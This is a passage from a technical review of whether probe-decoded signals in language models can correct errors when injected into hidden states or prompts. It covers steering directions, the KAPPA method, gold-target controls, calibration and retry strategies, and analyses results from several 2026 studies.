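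Subtracting the error direction tests the claim more directly, and in the larger model it raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. The paper doesn't discuss this gain or say how many problems it used, but all the percentages for that model are consistent with a set of 15. If there were 15, the gain was two problems, too few to show whether the direction matters.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong

The probes in the trivia and mathematics studies read an *error signal*, which indicates whether the model's answer is wrong. An *answer signal* would indicate the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, an error signal also identifies the right one, because ruling out one leaves the other. With 25 equally likely answers, as in the lock and mutex task, ruling out one lowers the uncertainty only from 4.64 bits to 4.58, and for an open-ended question the reduction is negligible.

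Steering can be very effective when the model's output is the property the probe reads. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), models labelled statements as true or false, and pushing activations along a truth direction switched the label in almost all cases for every model except Qwen. Switches in both directions counted, whether or not the original label was right, so the result shows that steering can control the label, but not that it improves accuracy.

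An error signal can also control whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B could decline to answer questions. It declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured in one experiment both how often steered models declined to answer and how often they corrected their errors. Three models answered 4,000 short factual questions six times each, and could reply "I don't know". The researchers pushed each model's activations towards "unknown". They computed this direction by taking the average activations for questions the model never answered correctly and subtracting the average for questions it answered correctly at least once. The share of "I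 don't know" replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model had kept changing its wrong answer, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had repeated the same wrong answer.

The push rarely produced the right answer, even when the model was able to give it. When a model's main answer was wrong but another attempt had been right, the push corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers in the three models. Random pushes that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, but nothing in the results suggests that the push helped retrieve facts.

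The lack of an answer signal is therefore enough to explain the trivia result, if the pushes worked as intended, and it plausibly explains the mathematics result. It doesn't apply to the triage study, where the question was whether a message contains a hazard and the probe read the yes-or-no answer itself.

### Directions for reading and directions for pushing

A probe may also read the right property along a direction that is no good for changing it. Suppose the hidden state is

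$$h = (z + n,\; n),$$

where $z$ is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and $n$ is random noise with an average of zero. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ cancels the noise and reads $z$ perfectly. Now suppose that the later layers simply add the two coordinates. Their score is $z + 2n$, which has the wrong sign when the noise is strong enough. Adding a vector along $(1, -1)$ doesn't change this score at all, because the two coordinates move by equal and opposite amounts. The average states for "yes" and "no" differ by $(2, 0)$, and a push along that direction does change the score.

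Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma_W$ describes how the states vary within each class, their directions are

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that accounts for the noise, as a good probe does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference between the averages. All directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

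For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering directions were closer to the difference between averages than the best probing directions were. The best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but as steering vectors they shifted the model's preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as that difference. So a probe's direction can steer well, but the probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

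This could help explain the weak steering in the mathematics study, where Yuan et al. used the probe's weights. Basu et al. and Roy et al. both used differences between averages, so their results need another explanation.

Those differences can still reflect something that accompanies errors without causing them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that truth probes can fail when a statement is simply negated, which suggests they pick up features correlated with truth in their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated a general truth direction from domain-specific ones. Pushing along most of the domain-specific directions made a model more truthful, while pushing along the general one made it slightly less truthful. The effect was larger when the model was already confident, so the researchers think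 the push strengthened correct knowledge rather than correcting wrong answers.

### When the error direction is also part of the reasoning

The opposite problem occurs when a direction affects the later layers in more than one way. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) provides the evidence, with better controls than the other three studies. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice medical questions. Liu focused on wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of ten attempts, so missing knowledge could not be the main cause. A probe distinguished these wrong attempts from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy.

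Liu then tried 29 versions of steering, most of them on 1,273 test questions. The versions included differences between averages, probe weights and pushes at several layers at once. None reliably raised accuracy, and the main version changed it by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering still changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined more closely. The same code could also steer the model towards refusing requests, which is a standard test that steering works.

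Pushing activations along the direction shared by all error types, from wrong attempts towards correct ones, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the direction for the errors Liu studied lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas deleting random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The decoded direction was therefore more than a correlate.

Liu attributes the failure to overlap between the error signal and the calculation needed to answer the question. About 88% of the error direction was shared with a general direction separating wrong from correct attempts, while the refusal direction shared almost nothing with it. A probe can pick out the error signal from this mixture, but pushing along the direction changes everything in the mixture. Liu acknowledges that the direction may instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning, which would fit the data equally well.

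The experiments are strong evidence against large gains but not against small ones. Liu calculates that a true benefit of 2.5 points would almost certainly have shown up in at least one of 29 attempts, but the calculation treats the attempts as independent even though they shared the same test questions and many of the same directions. A small neural network trained to adjust the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. Some improvement was therefore possible at that point in the model, though not with a fixed linear push.

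### Pushing in the wrong place

Pushing along a good direction still has no effect if the later layers don't respond to it at the chosen position. In the triage study, the probe read an average over the whole message, but the push changed only the last token. The information about a hazard might be at the words that describe the symptoms, which the push didn't change. Roy and colleagues also pushed just once, at one position, before the answer began.

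Later processing may also undo a push, as Basu and colleagues suggest. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic. The model sometimes interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the original question while the steering vector was still active. But this recovery happened over the course of a written answer, so it doesn't show that a network's layers cancel a push within a single token, as the autoencoder result would require.

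A gold-target control could show whether steering failed because the site was wrong or because the direction was wrong. None of the three main studies included this control or a test of its code on a behaviour known to respond to steering. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran the control, and in their task, pushing activations towards the decoded answer corrected many errors.

### Leaving the normal range of activations

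The later layers learned to process hidden states that real text produces, and may handle other states badly. *Why Steering Works* models this by assuming that normal states lie near a curved surface and that the later layers become less reliable as a push moves a state farther from it.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested straight pushes on questions like "What is four days after Monday?" If a network arranges the days of the week in a ring, a straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no days. In the experiments, straight pushes produced output patterns far from the model's normal ones. Moving along a curve fitted to real activations gave a smooth transition from one answer to the next.

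*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one, a steered hidden state doesn't exactly match the state produced by any real prompt. This does little to explain why corrections fail, because it holds for pushes of any size, whether or not the steering works. Success should depend more on how far the state is pushed.

The blending experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits this explanation better than it fits theirs. Replacing the smaller model's states with ones from a correct attempt, which real text had at least produced, left it with 35% accuracy. An equal blend of the original and copied states changed the originals less, yet accuracy fell to zero. Liu also found that stronger pushes could do harm. One version gained an insignificant 1.5 points at first but lost 3.8 at a higher strength.

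The triage results suggest the opposite, because the strongest push corrected the most misses and lost the fewest detections. Roy and colleagues don't report how their pushes affected answers that were already right, so their study provides no evidence on this point.

If the problem is pushing too hard, choosing the strength separately for each input should help. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) optimise the direction, calibrate when and how far to push, and let the model abstain when no confident correction is possible. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the method pushes along a probe's own direction and sets the strength separately for each token. Hedström and colleagues report that it reduced errors across several datasets and model families without worsening performance.

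## When does adding the decoded answer to the hidden state help?

In the lock and mutex task, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted each prompt's hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, and accuracy rose in all eight models they tested. Two other methods from 2026 also use a probe to determine how to change each input's hidden states, with reported gains for both. But all three mainly involve choosing among a few known answers, and in most cases outputting the probe's answer directly would probably have worked at least as well.

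### What the probes could read

On prompts models got wrong, probes beat the 12.5% baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points. How well the probes followed a change of question varied widely between models.

Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight items in turn. The probes' accuracy ranged from 11% for Pythia-410M to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and only Pythia-410M failed to beat the baseline. In a separately written version of the experiment, with four pairs and no interference, the researchers changed the item in the question. The probe then decoded the new item's word 73% to 87% of the time and the old item's word 10% to 13% of the time.

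The signal was much weaker when the task involved more than remembering a pair. Probes on Pythia-1.4B did little better than the baseline on examples the model got wrong when a later instruction replaced one of the words or a pair applied only within part of the prompt, so there was hardly any decoded answer to inject.

### The injection step by step

The injection experiments used a different version of the task, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like interference. The researchers again split the prompts three ways, and chose the layer where the probe was most accurate on validation prompts that the model got wrong. On each test prompt, the probe's answer $\hat{c}$ was one of the six listed words. If it differed from the model's answer $e$, the researchers added $\alpha \lVert h \rVert\, \mathrm{unit}(\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e)$ to the hidden state at the final token and ran the remaining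 layers. Here $\mu_c$ is the average state for training prompts whose correct answer is $c$. If the two answers matched, the researchers left the hidden state unchanged.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state, which is a large change. Each model answered 400 test prompts. Guessing at random among the six words would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, true answer |
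|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 4% | 100% |
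| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

The average gain was 16.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 28.0. Individual models gained between 0.7 points (Qwen2.5-14B) and 43.0 (Pythia-1.4B). Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with new prompts on the four models they describe as having the highest failure rates, and accuracy rose in all twelve runs. Random directions of the same length repaired far fewer errors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the network.

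How much the injection helps depends largely on how many right answers it spoils. Qwen2.5-14B made about 44 errors, and the injection corrected roughly 23 of them. But it also spoiled roughly 21 of the 356 right answers, so there was almost no net gain. A more accurate model has more right answers that a mistaken probe can spoil.

A less drastic use of the probe is to treat its disagreement with the model as a warning that the model may be wrong. On the eight-pair task, a score based on this disagreement detected errors better than the model's confidence did, by an average of 0.079 AUROC. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's output was only 0.025, and the interval for that difference included zero.

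### A wrong answer or the wrong place

An injection can fail because the probe decodes the wrong answer or because the later layers barely respond to a push at that site. The gold-target control distinguishes these two causes by pushing towards the true answer.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, pushing the hidden state towards the true answer repaired 94% of errors, while pushing it towards the probe's answer repaired 31%, so the main problem was the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, pushing towards the true answer repaired only 18%, so even a perfect probe would have helped little. Both the probe and the push itself limited repair in Qwen2.5-7B, where pushing towards the true answer repaired 54% of errors and pushing towards the probe's answer repaired 29%.

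The researchers corrected 99% of DeepSeek's errors by adding the difference between the two words' output vectors at the final block, so a bug in their code does not explain why their main injection failed. They made that injection at layer 14 of 32, and it evidently had little effect on the later layers. They chose layer 14 because the probe was accurate there, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where an injection will work, so another layer might have done better. Writing the decoded pair into the prompt raised the same model's accuracy by about 41 points in another version of the task.

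The gold-target control also explains some weaker results on smaller models. The separately written experiment used a fixed injection site. Pushing towards the decoded answer there repaired 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four models from other families, which had 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Pushing towards the true answer repaired only 13% to 38% in those four, so the site was again a large part of the problem.

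This control can show that intervening at a site works, but not that a probe could exploit it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models that miscount up to nine objects in a picture. They shifted the hidden state in the direction from the probe's weight vector for the model's count to its weight vector for the true count. This raised accuracy on all four of their synthetic datasets, while shifts in random directions lowered it. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to these directions, but not how many errors a decoded count would correct, because the true count determined the shift.

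When the model is already right, its answer and the true answer are the same, so the vector added to the hidden state is zero. Using the true answer therefore never made a right answer wrong, but this isn't evidence of safety either.

### Outputting the probe's answer in the binding task

Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the probe alone, but their results at other strengths give a good indication of it. In six of the eight models, the share of right answers that were kept did not change, to the nearest percentage point, when $\alpha$ rose from 0.5 to 2. The simplest explanation is that every push away from a right answer already succeeded at 0.5, and that the right answers that were kept were those where the probe agreed, so there was no push.

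If so, none of those six models can outperform its probe after injection, because it would sometimes have to give the right answer when the injection pushes it away from that answer.

For Pythia-1.4B, it is possible to estimate the probe's accuracy. The probe's answer repaired 67% of errors and the true answer repaired 94%. If a correct decode works as often as the true answer does on average, and a wrong decode never repairs anything, the probe was right on about 67/94, or 71%, of the errors. It was also right on about 93% of the prompts that the model got right. Together these give

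$$0.323 \times 0.93 + 0.677 \times 0.71 \approx 0.78.$$

The injected model scored 75.2% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 77.6% at $\alpha = 2$, approaching the probe's estimated accuracy as the injection got stronger. Injection therefore seems to be an indirect way of outputting the probe's answer in this task. The experiment still shows that the later layers can turn the decoded signal into the right word.

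The answer was also always a single word from a short list. A coding agent would have to use the pairing partway through a longer task, where a probe's one-word answer would not be enough and injection might have an advantage. Nobody has tested this method in that setting. An agent also often has to work out the values it needs. On a task that tracks the changing contents of boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes read the initial contents 54% to 87% of the time but the current contents at most 29%.

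### The same injection during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the injection on published snapshots of Pythia from different stages of training. At step 8,000, it lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At step 143,000, the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. In Pythia-6.9B, it lowered accuracy from 20.1% to 19.0% at the earlier step and raised it from 32.1% to 59.7% at the later one.

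They also compared targets, this time building the push from the probe's weight vectors for the two answers. These are the shares of errors repaired:

| Model | Training step | True answer | Probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
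| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, the later layers of Pythia-1.4B already responded well to a push towards the true answer. The probe's push is identical to that one when the probe is right, so the 61-point difference in their repair rates means the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the errors. On a separate set of prompts, the share of errors where the probe was right rose from 23% at step 8,000 to 83% at the end of training. Better decoding is probably the main reason injection began to help this model. In Pythia-6.9B, the repair rate for the true answer also nearly doubled over the same period, so the response to the push must have changed too.

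Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim to have identified the cause of the improvement. They saved totals, not the outcome for each prompt, so they cannot check how often a correct decode led to a repair. They also chose a new layer at each checkpoint, and the prompts a model gets wrong change during training. Clearer hidden states, a better choice of layer and more responsive later layers could each account for part of the improvement.

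Further training can also make an existing probe less accurate. While an OLMo model was learning to write code by reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of probes refitted during training fell only to 79.2%. Anyone using a probe to repair a model would need to refit the probe after each update.

### Matching what the model will say to what a probe reads

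Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested a related method, KAPPA, on standard benchmarks. They train two linear probes on the hidden state just before the model picks an option. The *knowledge probe* predicts the right option, and the *prediction probe* predicts the option the model will choose. Each gives one score per option:

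$$s_{\text{know}} = W_{\text{know}}^{\top} h + b_{\text{know}}, \qquad s_{\text{pred}} = W_{\text{pred}}^{\top} h + b_{\text{pred}}.$$

KAPPA then makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pred}} \left(W_{\text{pred}}^{\top} W_{\text{pred}}\right)^{-1} (s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{pred}}).$$

KAPPA changes the hidden state only along the directions that the prediction probe reads, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap between those directions. In the earlier example with $h = (2, -0.5)$, suppose the knowledge probe reads the first coordinate and the prediction probe reads the second. KAPPA replaces the second coordinate with 2. The output of the frozen reader $(0.1, 1)$ then rises from −0.3 to 2.2, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

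Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed several, which made the intervention much stronger than simple matching requires. The formula is still a fixed matrix times $h$ plus a constant, so KAPPA is a linear injection and only reweights what the hidden state already contains.

Park and colleagues explain the errors geometrically. The two probes' directions were on average 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers and close to 90° in later ones, which is about the angle between random directions. Across eight benchmarks, the angle was larger where Llama 3.1 8B and its knowledge probe disagreed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.976. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.619 and not statistically significant. Large angles are consistent with the model keeping its choice separate from the evidence for the right answer,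 but both sets of directions come from trained probes, so the angles may also reflect how the probes handle noise.

These are the accuracies with KAPPA applied at six layers. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| Benchmark | Llama alone | Llama with KAPPA | Llama's probe | Qwen alone | Qwen with KAPPA | Qwen's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
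| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| BBH, language | 59.6% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ, age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6% | 68.8% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

KAPPA raised accuracy in every row, usually by more than a fixed steering vector did. On TruthfulQA, the fixed vector took Llama only to 62.3%. However, the knowledge probe alone did at least as well as KAPPA in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and in the twelfth it was 0.2 points behind. Some of the differences were large. Qwen's probe beat KAPPA by 16 points on TruthfulQA, so the injection gave only a quarter of the improvement that outputting the probe's answer would have given.

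KAPPA can also lower accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. Qwen3 14B scored 63.5% on GSM8K, and its knowledge probe scored 56.6%. KAPPA lowered the model's accuracy to between 53.0% and 61.3%, depending on the number of layers changed. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's on validation questions would reveal this risk beforehand.

Questions without options are a more interesting test, because the knowledge probe can only choose among options and so can't answer them. Park and colleagues applied KAPPA at every token as Qwen2.5 7B wrote its answers, using the probes trained on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and from 89.7% to 89.9% on the BBQ age questions, but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. They give no confidence intervals for these changes. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence that injection can improve answers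 where the probe can't give one. The 2.5-point gain is slightly larger than the 1.8 points KAPPA added on the multiple-choice version, also by changing a single layer.

When Qwen had to pick an option at once, KAPPA raised its GSM8K accuracy only from 47.8% to 49.2%. Qwen got 91.6% when it could write its own answer, presumably because it could then work through the steps.

Moving the probes to a new benchmark had mixed results. Using TruthfulQA's probes on the BBQ age questions raised Llama's agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 points, even though the two benchmarks differ in the number of options and their labels. Most other transfers raised agreement only slightly or lowered it. These figures measure agreement with a probe, not accuracy.

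### Correcting a general preference

Some of KAPPA's gains may come from correcting a bias towards certain kinds of answer. About half of the BBQ questions contain too little information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while its knowledge probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe trained on thousands of labelled questions can learn that "undetermined" is often right. Pushing the model towards that option would raise accuracy even if the probe had little evidence about any particular question.

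Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* how much a model can gain from correcting a bias without a probe or an injection. They asked models whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given some premises. On one set of 1,000 artificial logic problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored "unknown" highest 999 times, so its accuracy was 33.3%. To correct this, they added a constant to each answer's score, using the same three constants for every problem, and chose them so that the three answers came out about equally often.

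On one problem where the right answer was "true", the original scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to the first and 1.55 to the second raised them to −2.64 and −4.63, which gave "true" the highest score. This correction brought accuracy on the whole set to 60.2%. It needs no labelled examples, but it assumes the experimenter knows how common each answer should be. Yan and colleagues report that as few as 25 unlabelled problems were enough to recover 9 to 34 points across the Qwen models.

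A linear probe reached 83.0% on the same problems, so the constants recovered a little over half of the difference between the model and the probe. The rest may require a signal specific to each problem. Without the constants as a baseline, an injection that raised accuracy from 33% to 60% would look like strong evidence that the model was using the decoded answers. Neither Park and colleagues nor Ravulapalli and colleagues report such a baseline.

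### Letting a probe reduce overconfidence

If the output is a judgement about an answer, the injected signal doesn't have to contain the answer. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and then fill in a field to indicate whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time, including on most of its wrong answers.

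Their method, *probe-conditioned head intervention*, acts after the model has given its answer. A linear probe at layer 18 estimates the probability $p$ that a confident answer is wrong. In the next four layers, the method replaces the output $z$ of each attention head with

$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g - 1)\,s\bigr)\, z,$$

where $g$ is a number learned for that head. The gate $s$ equals $p$ if $p$ is at least 0.5, and zero otherwise. When $s$ is zero, the model runs as normal. When $s$ is close to one, each head's output is multiplied by roughly its own $g$, which may weaken or strengthen it. Training adjusts the 128 values of $g$ to turn "yes" into "no" on wrong answers while preserving "yes" on right ones, so this is no longer a completely frozen reader.

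Applying the method at the last token before the confidence value changed 82.2% of Qwen's unwarranted "yes" responses to "no", along with 10.8% of the warranted ones. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 11.7 percentage points. Applying the method at the five preceding tokens changed fewer responses (63.3% of the unwarranted and 5.1% of the warranted) but reduced the gap further, to 9.2 points. In Gemma3-4B, the method changed 52.5% of the unwarranted responses at the last token but only 9.5% at the earlier tokens.

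A fixed steering vector changed almost nothing in either model, but this was a weak comparison. The researchers tried vectors of length 1 to 8 and don't report the length of the hidden states, so even a vector of length 8 could be very small relative to them.

The experiments also don't test the simplest alternative, writing "no" whenever the probe's estimate reaches 0.5. At the last token, the method can change a response only when the gate is open, so the simple rule would correct at least 82.2% of Qwen's unwarranted "yes" responses and spoil at least 10.8% of the warranted ones. It is unknown whether the learned head adjustments give a better trade-off than moving the probe's threshold. For a numerical confidence, one could report $1 - p$ directly. The intervention would be more useful if it changed how a model expressed doubt in ordinary prose, where there is no single field to fill in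 from the probe, but the experiments cover only the yes-or-no format.

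## Does writing the decoded signal into the prompt help?

Writing the decoded signal into the prompt sends it through every layer as text, which the model was trained on, whereas an added vector reaches only the layers after the injection point. The experimenter doesn't have to choose an injection layer or strength, but has less control over the effect. The model can ignore the sentence, and a wrong sentence can mislead it.

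### Repeating the decoded pairing

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried this on the lock and mutex task with eight pairs per prompt. They decoded the pairing and repeated it just before the question. Across six models, with three runs each, accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 percentage points (95% interval 7.6 to 33.0). Inserting a control line in the same format but with a wrong word lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by an average of 9.6 points. In a third version, they repeated the decoded pairing only when their error detector flagged the prompt.

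| Model | No change | Decoded pairing | Decoded pairing, flagged prompts only | Wrong pairing | Probe alone, separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.8% | 47.7% | 43.8% | 11.9% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 21.5% | 61.7% | 56.6% | 15.3% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.9% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 24.9% | 21.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.9% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.1% | 86.7% | 89.3% | 62.4% | 51.5% |
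| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.1% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

The content of the line matters, but the models didn't simply copy it. A model that only copied the line would score zero when the line gave the wrong pairing, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct scored 83.7%. The original list remains in the prompt, and the models usually follow it when the line contradicts it.

The presence of the line also seems to matter, even when it only repeats the model's answer. The detector is based on disagreement between the probe and the model. If it flags every disagreement, the two decoded-pairing columns differ only on prompts where the probe and the model had already given the same answer. On that assumption, adding the line to those prompts raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points in the Pythia models and lowered it by 1 to 4 points in the others. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct lost 5.3 points in total, about half of them on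 prompts where the model had been right and the added line was correct.

In Pythia-1.4B, outputting the probe's answer would probably have worked much better than repeating it in the prompt. OLMo-2-7B, however, scored higher with the decoded pairing in its prompt than either the unaided model or the probe. This could happen if correct lines sway the model more than wrong ones do, and it would be an advantage over using the probe alone. But the probe's accuracy comes from a separate experiment, and the two experiments may have differed in more than their prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's unaided accuracy was 57.1% in that experiment and 76.1% in this one, although both nominally used the same task.

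### An unexplained result

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained the most, rising from 27.9% to 68.7%. Its probe was right only 21.3% of the time in the separate experiment, and on only 13.8% of the prompts the model got wrong. These figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose that a correct line always produces the right answer, and that a wrong line leaves accuracy at the 24.9% of the wrong-pairing control. If a share $p$ of the decoded lines is correct, accuracy is

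$$p + (1 - p) \times 0.249.$$

With $p = 0.213$, this gives 41%. Reaching 68.7% requires the probe to be right about 58% of the time. Pythia-6.9B has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with 47% expected and 61.7% reported.

The prompt experiment may have used a better probe, since it read layer 26 and the separate experiment read layers 29 and 30. The activation experiment, which read DeepSeek's layer 14, also gives a hint of how accurate a probe can be. Pushing towards the probe's answer repaired 10% of errors, and pushing towards the true answer repaired 18%. If pushing towards a correct decode also worked 18% of the time, the probe was right on roughly 10/18, or 56%, of the errors. That is close to the accuracy needed to explain the prompt result, though the activation experiment used six pairs instead of eight and had more training prompts.

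A mistake in the experiment, such as true answers leaking into the inserted lines, could also have produced the high score. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept only the totals for each run, so nobody can check how often the inserted word was right. They treat the prompt result as supporting evidence and base their causal claim on the activation experiment.

### When the signal is only an alarm

When a probe reads only an error signal, the obvious way to use it is to ask the model to try again.

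Yuan and colleagues, who had mostly failed to steer mathematical reasoning, also tested retries. Always asking for a revision lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 67% in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision left accuracy unchanged. Asking for a revision only when the true label showed the answer was wrong raised accuracy by 1 point in each model.

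The last result implies that no probe used to trigger these retries could raise accuracy by more than 1 point. A perfect trigger retries only wrong answers, so the 1-point gain means that revision corrected about 1 in 40 of the smaller model's errors and 1 in 30 of the larger model's. If always retrying corrected the same errors and still lowered accuracy by 3 points, it must have made about 4 right answers per 100 problems wrong. A better probe could prevent those new errors.

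The models could solve more of these problems than their revisions suggest. When Qwen2.5-3B attempted each problem three times from scratch, at least one solution was right for 73% of problems. Showing the model its failed solution may lead it to repeat the same approach. If so, having it start over would be a better response to an alarm than asking it to revise.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong value. A linear probe detected these planted errors with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model, but it could not predict which of them would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53).

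They tried three responses to the alarm. The first added an instruction to recheck the work. The second had the model recalculate the previous step and put the new value in the prompt in place of the old one. The third generated four versions of the next step and kept the one that the probe found least suspicious. These are the numbers of answers corrected and spoiled in Qwen2.5-3B:

| Planted error | Problems | Instruction to recheck | Previous step recalculated | Best of four versions |
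|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Result too high by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Result ten times too large | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to the type of error. Recalculating the step gained 37.5 points for wrong units and lost 18.2 for wrong percentage bases, but that loss is only two problems. The row of zeros for the recheck instruction is odd, because an extra sentence in a prompt usually changes a few answers by chance. It would be worth confirming that the instruction reached the model.

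Recalculating the step cut the share of cases that set off the alarm from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a matching rise in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the state the probe reads is not necessarily what causes the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that the planted errors did little damage. Even with every earlier step correct, the four models running in standard mode solved only 23% to 31% of the problems. Planting an error lowered their accuracy by at most 8 points, so removing it perfectly could restore no more than that. The net gain of 5 answers out of 65, or 7.7 points, is close to that maximum.

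The alarm also sounded on almost every problem with a planted error, so it did little to select among them. The first two responses would have given nearly the same results without a probe. The third also uses the probe to choose among the four versions, but a fair test would compare that choice with a random one.

### A more selective alarm

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, built an alarm that also selected what to add to the prompt. While solving a mathematics problem, the model paused and wrote several questions about its partial solution. A small neural network read the hidden states before and after each question and estimated the chance that the final answer would be right. If the lowest estimate was 0.6 or less, a second model, usually a copy of the first, answered the question with the highest estimate. The first model then rewrote its latest step with the second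 model's answer in the prompt.

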